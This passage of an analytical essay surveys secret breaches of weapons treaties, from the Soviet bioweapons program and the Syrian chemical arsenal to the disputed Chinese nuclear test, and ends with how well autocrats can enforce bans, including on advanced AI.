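Both figures can be right only if they measure different things. The 100 grams could be the weight of all the powder that left the building, most of it clumped, dead or too coarse to stay in the air, while the paper estimates only the fine spores that drifted over the city. Alibek's memoir is a weak source on the accident in any case, because he was not there. He dates it to the last Friday in March, but the reservists arrived the following Monday.

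### What the defectors added

Even a complete explanation of the epidemic did not prove that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Officials at Compound 19 said they had been developing a better anthrax vaccine, which the treaty allows, and a vaccine laboratory could have lost a gram of spores. Meselson and colleagues had identified the agent and put a rough upper limit on the amount released, but they wrote that it "remains to be learned" what the compound had been doing.

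Vladimir Pasechnik could explain the program's purpose. In 1974 a general had invited him to set up a biotechnology institute in Leningrad, with an unlimited budget for equipment and a promise that it would work on vaccines. The institute opened in 1981, and within two years he realized that it was part of a weapons program. Its staff of about 400 produced a form of plague that resisted antibiotics and could survive in the air, and studied how cruise missiles might spread it.

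Pasechnik was first allowed to travel abroad in 1989, when his superiors sent him to France to buy laboratory equipment. He went to the British embassy in Paris instead. His account suggested that the program was about ten times larger than Western governments had thought. Satellite photographs of his institute could not show that the army had commissioned it or what its scientists were trying to make. According to Smithson, Pasechnik also described a possible plan to spread disease secretly in cities so that the Soviet Union could deny responsibility.

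Alibek, who arrived in the United States in 1992, knew more about production. He reported that the Soviet Union made about two metric tons of antibiotic-resistant plague and 20 tons of smallpox a year and kept some weapons filled and ready. The CIA and the Pentagon concluded that he was exaggerating the quantities.

Americans later checked part of Alibek's account at Stepnogorsk, a plant he had once managed, which after 1991 was in independent Kazakhstan. They found ten four-story fermenters, each able to hold 20,000 liters. Smithson writes that the plant could have made 300 metric tons of anthrax in ten months. The findings confirm Alibek's account of the plant's capacity, but they do not show how much the Soviet Union actually produced.

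According to Alibek, Stepnogorsk had become so important because the leadership moved anthrax production there from the army's compound in Sverdlovsk after the accident. The plant had a civilian cover, so the first partial exposure of the program led the government to hide it better.

### A private complaint

The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty in a report to Congress in January 1984. Pasechnik later supplied much better evidence, but Britain and the United States did not make it public. On May 14, 1990, their ambassadors in Moscow, Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint protest to one of Gorbachev's aides. Zaikov's misleading letter to Gorbachev is dated the next day. Margaret Thatcher and President George H. W. Bush both raised the subject with Gorbachev that summer, and he denied that there was an offensive program. Britain did not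 let Pasechnik speak publicly until early 1993.

Both governments had good reasons for discretion. They were negotiating with Gorbachev over German reunification and large cuts in nuclear and conventional weapons, and a public scandal could have endangered those talks and strengthened his opponents at home. But their discretion also kept the evidence from the treaty's other parties, and the Soviet government faced almost no consequences for its denials.

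In return for their silence, the British and American governments were able to send experts to four Biopreparat institutes, including Pasechnik's, in January 1991. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, the experts saw a chamber that appeared to be designed for testing germs dispersed by explosions. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, an employee mentioned work on smallpox, but senior staff denied it. The institute had no international permission to keep the virus. Alibek was one of the officials responsible for deceiving the visitors.

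On the return visit that December, Alibek toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation. He became convinced that the United States really had abandoned its program and left Biopreparat soon afterwards, which neither side had planned. Seeing the sites did more to change his mind than official assurances had.

### The trilateral inspections

Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet program had continued, and he ordered an end to it. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement meant to confirm that it had stopped. Under the statement, Britain and the United States could visit Russia's nonmilitary biological sites, take samples and interview staff. Russia would then make similar visits to theirs. After those visits, the three governments would negotiate rules for visiting military sites.

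Western teams visited an institute and a vaccine plant at Pokrov in October 1993 and plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk in January 1994. At Pokrov, which officially made vaccines for farm animals, they found hardened bunkers and equipment for growing viruses in huge numbers of eggs. Russian officials denied that the site had ever had a military purpose. The visitors saw more capacity than vaccine production seemed to require, but they could not force the officials to explain it.

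The Russians used the same ambiguity during their visits in 1994. They toured a plant at Vigo, Indiana, that the U.S. Army had built during the Second World War to make anthrax weapons. Pfizer had since bought the plant and used it to make antibiotics. The Russian team treated the old equipment as evidence that the Americans had kept a reserve capacity. Pfizer and other companies disliked having foreign inspectors near their trade secrets.

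The process broke down over the military sites. Russia insisted on equal access to Western military laboratories, including some in other countries, and the three governments never agreed on the rules. The talks had died out by the mid-1990s. No outside team inspected the army's main institutes at Sergiyev Posad, Kirov and Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk), the last of which is Compound 19.

The order of the visits was a serious weakness, because the Ministry of Defense could let foreigners into Biopreparat's buildings without opening any of its own. The statement set no deadline for military visits and no penalty for refusing them. Western governments were also reluctant to press Yeltsin, whose help they needed to secure the former Soviet Union's nuclear weapons.

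It is hard to say how far exposure itself reduced the program. Smithson writes that the collapse of the Soviet economy in 1991 essentially halted the work before factories had produced the most novel agents. The economic collapse may therefore have reduced the program more than the protests or the visits did.

### Allegations against Russia today

In its annual compliance report of April 2025, the State Department (2025) says that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program", in violation of the treaty. It says Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet program and can now produce and deploy biological agents for a range of military purposes. It is more cautious about China and Iran, saying that their activities raise concerns about compliance.

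The report's main example of current activity is a multimillion-dollar renovation of the military institute at Sergiyev Posad, which once turned viruses into weapons. It also says that Russia has never disclosed its Ministry of Defense sites in its annual declarations under the treaty, and that Russian law makes it a crime to reveal information about the Soviet program. The State Department and Russia did not discuss the matter in 2024, although the United States that year sanctioned three Russian government bodies and four companies linked to chemical and biological weapons.

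The unclassified report contains no public evidence that Russia has made a weapon recently. A government might renovate a virus institute for defense or hide an old program out of embarrassment. Some of the text also looks reused, because it describes Yeltsin's decree as "nearly 30 years" old when it was 33. The secrecy is well documented, but readers have to take the finding of an active program largely on trust.

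Ford (2020), then a State Department official, argues in *Russian Arms Control Compliance* that Moscow's violations have varied with the international climate, easing after the Cold War and growing again as relations worsened. The biological program does not fit this pattern well, since Soviet leaders expanded it during détente and, according to the State Department itself, Russia continued it through the friendlier 1990s.

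A death in Siberia in the fall of 2026 showed how little outsiders can still learn. *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (Young, 2026) reports that local news outlets attributed the death of a 28-year-old researcher at the Irkutsk anti-plague institute to plague caught in a laboratory accident. Officials said the cause was pneumonia of unknown origin. They monitored nearly 200 of the researcher's contacts and then announced they had found no dangerous infections. *WHO Says Russia Reports No Plague Cases in Irkutsk* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the World Health Organization passed on Russia's statement that there had been no plague cases but continued to ask what had caused the pneumonia.

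The United States sent Russia a formal diplomatic complaint, as ABC News' *US issues formal complaint to Russia over response to suspected death* (2026) reported. The complaint asked for more openness and did not allege weapons work. The news traveled faster than in 1979, when almost a year passed before the Western press reported the Sverdlovsk epidemic.

Russia rejects the American findings. Maria Zakharova, the Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, said the 2021 compliance report lacked "any conclusive evidence" and dismissed it as "information noise", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. She also accused Washington of concealing its own failures to comply.

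More recently, Russia has responded by accusing Ukraine. Feshchuk's *Документы нацразведки США подтверждают нарушение Киевом Конвенции о биооружии*, published on a Russian state news site in June 2026, covers a Ministry of Defense briefing about documents released by the U.S. director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard. Alexei Rtishchev, the general who commands Russia's chemical and biological defense troops, called the documents further proof that Ukraine had violated the convention and said Russia would demand an explanation in international forums.

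## Other secret breaches, by autocracies and by democracies

The Soviet Union committed the largest secret breach on record, but other governments, including some democracies, have committed smaller ones. The table compares eleven cases, most of which involve the bioweapons ban or the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under that treaty, every party except the five recognized nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency check its nuclear material.

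Three of the governments are hard to classify as autocracies or democracies. Weimar Germany (1919 to 1933) had free elections, but its army largely ran its own affairs. South Korea began its nuclear experiments under military rule and did more as a democracy. South Africa under apartheid had elections, courts and newspapers but denied the vote to its Black majority.

| Case | Promise | Breach | Time hidden | What revealed it | What followed |
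|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Secret uranium enrichment | About 9 years | Inspections after defeat in war, 1991 | Dismantling; stronger inspection rules worldwide |
| Iraq, biological | Bioweapons ban, signed in 1972 but not ratified until 1991 | Anthrax and toxin weapons | About 12 years | UN inspectors, then a defector, 1995 | Destruction of the main plant |
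| Libya, nuclear | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Secret experiments; purchase of centrifuges and a bomb design | About 20 years | Foreign intelligence and a seized cargo, 2003 | Public renunciation |
| North Korea, plutonium | Non-Proliferation Treaty | More plutonium work than it declared | About 3 years | Inspectors' chemical analysis, 1992 | Threat to leave, then a freeze in 1994 |
| North Korea, enrichment | The 1994 freeze and a 1992 pact with South Korea | Secret uranium enrichment | About 5 years | American intelligence, 2002 | Open exit in 2003; nuclear test in 2006 |
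| Syria | Chemical Weapons Convention | Undeclared munitions, chemicals and sites | Under suspicion from 2014; found in 2026 | Inspectors' questions, then the ruler's fall | Destruction of 42 bombs so far |
| Weimar Germany | Treaty of Versailles | Military aircraft, pilots and shells in the Soviet Union | About 5 years | A newspaper and a speech in parliament, 1926 | Fall of the cabinet; the work continued |
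| United States, CIA toxins | Presidential orders of 1969 and 1970; later the bioweapons ban | Kept shellfish toxin and cobra venom | 5 years | A CIA officer, then Senate hearings, 1975 | Closer oversight |
| United States, Clear Vision (disputed) | Bioweapons ban | Tests of copied Soviet bomblets | About 4 years | A newspaper, 2001 | No formal complaint |
| South Korea | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Small plutonium and enrichment experiments | 4 to 22 years | Its own declaration, 2004 | A rebuke without penalties |
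| South Africa | Bioweapons ban | Germs and poisons for use against opponents | About 16 years | A drug arrest and a truth commission, 1997–98 | Trial and acquittal of the program's head |

### Iraq

Iraq hid its nuclear program from inspectors who were already visiting the country. They regularly checked the nuclear material at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main research center, and found it in place. In practice, inspectors looked only at material and buildings that a government had declared. Elsewhere in the same complex, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of the isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Their main method used giant magnets, which the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned as inefficient, so hardly anyone abroad was looking for it.

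Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War gave UN inspectors the right to search wherever they liked. That June they went to a military site near Fallujah and photographed trucks driving away with magnet equipment for enriching uranium, while Iraqi guards fired into the air. The government admitted the enrichment work in July.

The biological program took four more years to expose. It was also a weaker breach, because Iraq had signed the bioweapons ban in 1972 but did not ratify it until the ceasefire terms of 1991 required it to. Until then, international law obliged Iraq as a signatory not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but the full ban did not bind it.

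Smithson estimates that about 500 people worked on Iraq's biological weapons, less than 1 percent of her figure for the Soviet Union. A handful of them made the decisions, the most important being Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who ran both a security service and the commission for military industry. He chose the agents and the delivery systems, and in 1990 he ordered a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant to switch to making botulinum toxin. The Ministry of Defense was apparently only a customer. The researchers worked under the guise of agricultural science, and the Ministry of Trade bought their supplies, including 39 tons of nutrients for growing bacteria, supposedly for the Ministry of Health.

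That purchase helped expose the program. Early in 1995 the inspectors compared the imports with what Iraqi hospitals could plausibly have used and found that many tons were unaccounted for. On July 1 the government admitted that it had made biological agents but denied ever putting them into weapons.

On August 7 Kamel fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government did not know how much he would reveal, so it led the inspectors to a chicken farm full of documents and blamed him for hiding them. It then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and that after invading Kuwait it had begun a rushed plan to make one nuclear bomb from reactor fuel under international inspection. Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996, and the regime had him killed.

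The inspectors forced Iraq's first admission of its biological program five weeks before Kamel left, though popular accounts often credit him with exposing it. Smithson rightly argues that their success disproved the belief that biological inspections cannot work, but these inspectors had powers that no peacetime treaty provides. Iraq had lost a war and was under heavy sanctions until it satisfied them, and they still needed four years.

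### North Korea and Libya

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors under it until 1992. It told them that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel, in a single operation in 1990. The inspectors wiped dust from the equipment and sent the samples to laboratories abroad. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a steady rate, so the ratio between the two shows how long ago the plutonium was purified. The samples had several different ages, so North Korea had evidently separated plutonium at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

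The method could date the operations but not measure how much plutonium they had produced. Examining the waste would have helped, but American satellite photographs indicated that North Korea had hidden a waste site. When the agency demanded access in February 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision in June, and in 1994 it promised the United States that it would freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and new reactors.

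Inspectors stayed at the idle reactor and could see that the freeze was holding. Meanwhile, North Korea was acquiring centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium and need no reactor. American intelligence agencies inferred this largely from the country's foreign purchases, and American diplomats raised it in Pyongyang in October 2002. The North Korean government denied it, expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist a working enrichment plant. North Korea's second breach used a technology that the inspectors weren't monitoring, and a narrow agreement makes that kind of switch tempting.

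Libya bought from the same supplier, a smuggling network led by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. It had to buy because its own program barely functioned. In Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer describes laboratories that stood empty because some staff disliked the commute and others had taken second jobs. But a government that buys a weapons program abroad shares its secret with the sellers. British and American intelligence services had penetrated Khan's network, and in October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to an Italian port. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, renounced the program that December. His envoys had opened talks with Britain and the United States months earlier, so the seizure may have hurried the decision rather than caused it.

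Gaddafi also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared a stock of mustard agent. After rebels overthrew him in 2011, the new authorities reported more mustard agent, some of it in artillery shells he had never declared. Libya is a famous case of voluntary disarmament, but Gaddafi had still committed a smaller breach in secret, which apparently came out only because he lost power.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

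Syria followed the same pattern on a larger scale. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Under threat of American air strikes, President Bashar al-Assad joined the Chemical Weapons Convention a few weeks later and declared his arsenal. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty, verified the destruction of all the chemicals Syria had handed over and all 27 production facilities it had declared.

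The inspectors soon suspected that the declaration was incomplete. They raised 26 issues from 2014 onward and had resolved only seven by May 2026, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Assad's forces used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. In 2020 the OPCW gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had. Syria did not comply, and in 2021 the other parties suspended several of its rights under the treaty. The inspectors could show that the declaration was false, but they could not find what was missing while the government that had hidden it remained in power.

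After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let OPCW inspectors look. Besides the 26 sites Assad had declared, the OPCW has information on more than 100 others that may have been part of the program. Its inspectors found traces of a chemical warfare agent in buried barrels, and in May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared munitions. *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (The National, 2026) reports that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's representative to the OPCW, put the total at more than 70 rockets and bombs, along with ingredients for sarin. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta.

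A British diplomat said the find "demonstrates unequivocally" that Assad's claim to have had no active program after 2014 was false, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*. The claim was false, but the sarin attack of 2017 is much stronger evidence than the munitions that some capability survived. The American delegate described the bombs and rockets awaiting destruction as empty, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting that September. Empty casings could be left over from before 2013, so they prove only that the declaration was incomplete.

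Syria added the finds to its declaration in June 2026, and the OPCW's governing council restored Syria's rights in July. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first destroyed in Syria since 2014. In early November, they identified what they believe to be equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Syrian authorities have arrested 18 suspects, including senior officers and officials (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*).

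A complete account may never exist. The new authorities have handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, but 75 undeclared gas cylinders disappeared from one site before inspectors could examine them. Israeli aircraft also bombed known chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall. Katoub told Flatoff's magazine that he did not expect a "100-percent accurate" declaration.

### Weimar Germany

The Treaty of Versailles, which ended the First World War with Germany, limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned it from having military aircraft, tanks and poison gas. In the early 1920s the army secretly arranged to get some of these weapons in the Soviet Union, with the help of a few senior politicians. The Junkers company built aircraft near Moscow, Soviet factories made shells for Germany, and from 1925 German pilots trained at Lipetsk, south of Moscow.

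Junkers lost money on its factory, quarreled with the government over compensation, and set out its grievances in a memorandum that reached members of parliament. On December 3, 1926, the *Manchester Guardian*, a British newspaper, published details of the secret cooperation. Two weeks later the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann described it in parliament while right-wing members shouted that he was a traitor. The cabinet lost a vote of confidence the next day.

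The secret work continued under the next cabinet, which kept the same defense minister. The pilots trained at Lipetsk until 1933, and a tank school opened near Kazan in 1929. Allied governments had just welcomed Germany into the League of Nations and did not want a quarrel, so they withdrew their arms inspectors on schedule at the end of January 1927. In 1931 a German court sentenced the editor Carl von Ossietzky to 18 months in prison because his magazine had written about the army's secret aviation. A free press and parliament could reveal the breach, but most German politicians considered the treaty unjust and saw no reason to stop the violations.

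### The CIA's toxins and a copied bomblet

The American case of 1975 involved much smaller quantities and a government that wanted to comply. The anthrax and smallpox that Wampler lists belonged to a stock the CIA had kept at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Searchers found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom in a little-used storeroom. People familiar with the project believed someone had destroyed the rest of the stock, but the CIA could find no records to confirm it.

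CIA director William Colby explained the discovery in Senate testimony published in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976). He had repeatedly told staff to report any past activity that might now look questionable. In April 1975 an officer with no direct part in the project mentioned the agency's old relationship with Fort Detrick, and a search of the storage rooms followed. Only two or three CIA officers at a time had access to the work, and they wrote very little down, so the breach stayed hidden from the agency's own leaders as well as from foreigners.

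It is unclear whether anyone saw keeping the toxin as disobedience. Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons* reported evidence that middle-ranking officials had deliberately ignored President Nixon's order. Nathan Gordon, who had headed the branch that stored the toxin, told the Church Committee that nobody had told him of an instruction from the agency's leaders to destroy it. The two accounts could both be true if they describe different people.

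The officials had broken a presidential order for five years when the toxin turned up, but the treaty's deadline had not yet passed. Nixon's renunciation, which he extended to toxins in February 1970, was only a national policy, and the treaty gave its parties nine months from March 1975 to destroy their stocks. Senator Frank Church, the committee's chairman, was therefore imprecise when he said the agency had kept the poisons for five years after the United States made an international commitment to give them up.

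The dispute over Project Clear Vision is about what the treaty prohibits. Between 1997 and 2000, a CIA contractor tested copies of a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb designed to scatter germs, to learn how well it worked. *The New York Times* revealed the project in September 2001. American officials called it defensive and therefore legal. Critics replied that the treaty's exception for protective work covers germs but not weapons. Article I bans delivery equipment "designed" for hostile use, so the project's legality depends on whether a copy made for study counts as designed for hostile use because the original was.

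The secrecy is harder to defend. The United States did not mention the project in its annual declarations to the treaty's other parties. If Russia had secretly tested an American bomblet and called the work defensive, American officials would probably not have accepted the explanation. The *Times* story appeared a few weeks after the United States rejected the proposed inspection protocol.

### South Korea and South Africa

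The discoveries in Iraq led the International Atomic Energy Agency to write a stronger inspection agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997, which requires states to declare more of their research and lets inspectors visit more places. South Korea brought it into force in February 2004. That August its government disclosed unreported experiments in which scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. Inspectors had already found suspicious traces of plutonium in the late 1990s and had been asking about them.

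The scientists had separated only about 0.7 grams of plutonium, while the agency treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. They had enriched only about 200 milligrams of uranium, though some of it came close to weapons grade. The government said that they had acted without its knowledge. The agency's board expressed serious concern but did not refer South Korea to the Security Council, although it referred Iran in 2006. The difference in scale justified some leniency, and South Korea had reported itself, but its alliance with the United States may also have helped.

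South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, but it did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it dismantled them before joining in 1991. It disclosed them in 1993. Its biological weapons work did violate the Biological Weapons Convention, which it had ratified in 1975. From 1981 an army doctor, Wouter Basson, ran Project Coast, whose front companies grew anthrax and other germs and prepared poisoned food, drink and cigarettes for use against opponents of apartheid.

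Britain and the United States knew enough by 1994 to protest privately to President F. W. de Klerk. The public learned most of the story after police arrested Basson on drug charges in January 1997 and then found trunks of project documents. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which was investigating the crimes of the apartheid years, held public hearings on the program in 1998. A court acquitted Basson of all charges in 2002.

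### The accusation that China tested a bomb

It is still disputed whether China has secretly breached the nuclear test ban. On February 6, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly carried out a nuclear explosion on June 22, 2020. He also said China had prepared for tests with yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT.

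The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every nuclear explosion, however small, but it is not in force because nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it, including China and the United States, have not done so. China therefore has only the weaker duty of a signatory, as Iraq did under the bioweapons ban, though it has also declared a voluntary moratorium on testing. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), DiNanno's speech was the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. In a 2019 report, the United States had said only that China "probably" conducted weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018.

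The public evidence for the 2020 test is a faint tremor. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that a seismic station in Kazakhstan recorded it. An American official put its magnitude at 2.75. DiNanno said that China had used *decoupling*, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. An American scientific panel concluded in 2012 that decoupling in hard rock, like that at China's Lop Nur test site, can make an explosion's yield appear 20 to 40 times smaller. An explosion of 400 tons would then look like one of 10 to 20 tons.

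The CTBTO (2026), which monitors the test ban, says its network recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart that morning. Their coordinates are roughly 60 kilometers apart, though such weak signals are hard to locate precisely. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, and both events were far below that level, so it was "not possible to assess the cause of these events with confidence". This was more guarded than its February 6 statement, quoted in CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test.

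Other evidence is also inconclusive. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, could neither confirm nor refute the charge. It found that the signal had a feature of explosions, but that small earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station records them. CSIS, a Washington research institute, found no sign of a test that day in the satellite images it examined, but this is weak evidence against a deliberately hidden underground explosion. No other government had confirmed the allegation when the Polish institute PISM published *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) on February 17.

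A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American allegation of a Chinese nuclear test "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. China's envoy said his country had "never" violated the treaty, according to Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The suspicion about American motives has some basis. President Donald Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others, and DiNanno mentioned this just before he made the accusation. This possible motive does not make the accusation false, but it is a reason to want evidence that others can check.

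The treaty provides for on-site inspections that might have settled the matter, but they can't take place until it enters into force, and both the accuser and the accused have helped to prevent that. In May, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) still described the charge as unsubstantiated. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reported that the United States set off conventional explosives underground on September 30 to improve its ability to detect small nuclear blasts. On the public evidence, a secret test is possible but unproven.

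### Who exposes secret breaches

No newspaper, court or parliament in the autocracies in the table exposed its own country's breach while the ruler was in power. Foreigners exposed the breaches through laboratory samples, import records, satellite photographs and a diverted ship, or insiders talked after leaving, as Kamel did and as Pasechnik had done in the Soviet case. In Germany, the United States and South Africa, much of the exposure came from journalists, legislators, police officers or officials who worked in the open. This supports one point in the argument from silence, that autocrats can silence the people at home who would otherwise reveal a breach.

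An autocrat's breach does not necessarily stay hidden longer. Inspectors caught North Korea's false plutonium declaration within months of arriving, while South Korea's plutonium experiment stayed secret for 22 years, under both dictators and elected presidents. Part of the reason is size, since South Korea's 0.7 grams of plutonium was much easier to hide than a weapons factory. Access also mattered, because North Korea had let inspectors take samples, apparently without realizing how much they could learn from dust.

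Inspectors rarely get good access, and autocracies seldom grant it freely. Iraq opened its sites because it had lost a war, and Syria fully opened its own only after Assad fell. North Korea stopped cooperating once the inspectors asked for more access.

Free institutions can also miss breaches. A reporter or legislator can expose only what someone can tell them, and the CIA had limited its project to two or three people at a time. Most of the democratic breaches in the table were small enough for a few people to keep secret. Weimar Germany's was the largest, and it came out partly because a private company with a grievance knew about it.

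Governments that discover a breach do not always reveal it. Britain and the United States protested privately to Gorbachev in 1990 and to South Africa in 1994. The Allies let the 1926 revelations about Germany pass because they wanted better relations. Other parties to an agreement may therefore learn of a breach years after the best-informed governments do.

### Why the known cases cannot give a rate of cheating

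The table has six breaches by autocracies and five by democracies or mixed governments. This difference doesn't show that autocracies cheat slightly more often, because these are well-known cases, not a random sample, and even a complete list of discovered breaches would omit the undiscovered ones.

The number of discovered breaches is roughly the number that took place multiplied by the chance that a breach is discovered. Suppose that 30 percent of breaches by autocracies are discovered, because their rulers can silence insiders, and 80 percent of breaches by democracies. Six discovered breaches by autocracies would then imply about 20 in total, and five by democracies would imply about 6. If instead the chances are 75 percent and 25 percent, because intelligence services watch hostile autocracies closely and friendly democracies hardly at all, the same discoveries would imply 8 breaches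 by autocracies and 20 by democracies. Nobody knows the real percentages, and there are good reasons to expect errors in both directions.

Calculating a rate of cheating also requires a count of the promises that governments could have broken. Most parties to the bioweapons ban have never had a serious reason to want the weapons, so counting them all makes cheating look very rare. Counting only the states with a motive and the means would give a higher rate, but whoever chose those states might be influenced by knowing which ones had cheated.

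How secrets come out distorts the list further. Historians and inspectors learned a great deal about the Soviet Union, Iraq, Libya, Syria and South Africa because the old rulers lost power, while the governments of China and North Korea still control their own archives. Known cases therefore overrepresent regimes that fell. They also make concealment look shorter than it is, because a breach that is still secret after 40 years isn't counted in the average.

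One could in principle estimate how many breaches remain hidden by comparing those found by inspectors with those revealed by defectors, but the estimate would be too low. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many animals they have missed. They search an area twice and count the animals found both times. If one search finds eight animals, another finds six, and four are the same, the estimated total is 8 × 6 ÷ 4, or 12, although the searchers have seen only ten. The method requires independent searches, but defectors tell inspectors where to look, which increases the overlap and so lowers the estimate.

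Some accusations are false. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, claiming that it still had chemical and biological weapons and was again seeking nuclear ones. Inspectors had found no stockpiles in the months before the war, and American search teams found no active programs after it. Many officials had taken the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding its weapons well, partly because it had deceived inspectors thoroughly before 1995.

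## Whether a ruler can make a ban hold at home

The search teams found no active programs in Iraq because Saddam Hussein's people had obeyed his 1991 order to destroy the weapons. Iraq is one test of the argument from control, which assumes that people will stop when an autocrat orders them to. Russia, Libya and China are other tests.

### The case for Beijing's brakes

People who make this argument usually have China in mind. Its government can close a company or jail the managers without waiting for a court or a legislature. In November 2020, ten days after Jack Ma criticized financial regulators in a speech, the authorities suspended the stock market listing of Ant Group, the financial technology company he founded. Trading was due to start in two days, and Ant had expected to raise about $37 billion. An American company could have challenged the suspension in court.

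The political scientist Victor Shih applied this reasoning to AI in a May 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Shih said he was "all but certain" that someone at the headquarters of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, could "pull the plug" if necessary, because every major Chinese internet company has such people. He expects the Communist Party to place staff with the same power in all agencies and businesses that use advanced AI. He thinks the party fears that an enemy at home or abroad will use the technology to undermine its authority.

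*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, an essay from June 2026, builds on Shih's interview. It argues that a party preoccupied with holding power has a selfish reason to stop an AI that nobody controls, so people with a low opinion of the party have more reason to trust it on this one subject. The essay gives two signs that Beijing already accepts slower progress. Beijing has turned down Nvidia's H200 chips, although the United States lifted its ban on selling them, and has publicized court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI.

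China's refusal of foreign chips and the court rulings both suggest that Beijing can make companies give up something they want, which the argument from control requires. Neither is evidence of a government slowing AI because the technology is dangerous, since refusing foreign chips helps Chinese chipmakers and the rulings protect jobs.

Shih's example of a reason to shut AI down was AI-generated material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, spreading faster than censors could remove it. Staff hired to catch forbidden content might not recognize a dangerous capability. Patel also pointed out that when DeepSeek became famous, Xi Jinping met its founder and China's big technology companies rushed to adopt its model.

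The argument that a ruler can make a ban hold at home also appears in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI*, an online debate about whether the Chinese Communist Party or the U.S. government would make worse use of an AI as capable as people. One participant expects Xi to veto any project he dislikes, because companies have party officers in their management whom the owners are afraid to ignore. Another suggests that autocrats will restrict very powerful AI more than other rulers would, since it could become a rival or help one. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* adds that state control could reduce racing between Chinese developers, though its author thinks this effect is weak and still prefers an American lead.

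In 2026 some people who worry about AI went further and argued that the world might be safer if one person or a small group controlled the most powerful systems. They reasoned that if many people each had an AI that could invent new weapons, one of them would eventually use it to attack, but a ruler without rivals would have nothing to fear and could be generous. No ruler has ever been that secure, so nobody can test the claim about motives. The argument also depends on a machine that does exactly what its owner says. Until one exists, rulers have to work through officials, officers and scientists, who may not do as they are told.

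### Yeltsin's decree

In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin told the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, that the biological weapons program was still running and that the people in charge were fanatics who would not stop voluntarily. Rodric Braithwaite, the British ambassador, recorded the conversation in his memoirs. Yeltsin promised to close the institutes and retire the program's director. On April 11 he signed a decree that banned any biological work on Russian territory that violated the treaty.

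Yeltsin needed specialists to enforce the ban, and they came from the weapons programs. He chose Anatoly Kuntsevich, a general who had spent much of his career developing chemical weapons, to lead a new committee on chemical and biological disarmament. Yeltsin dismissed him in 1994, and Russian investigators later accused him of helping to send ingredients for chemical weapons to Syria.

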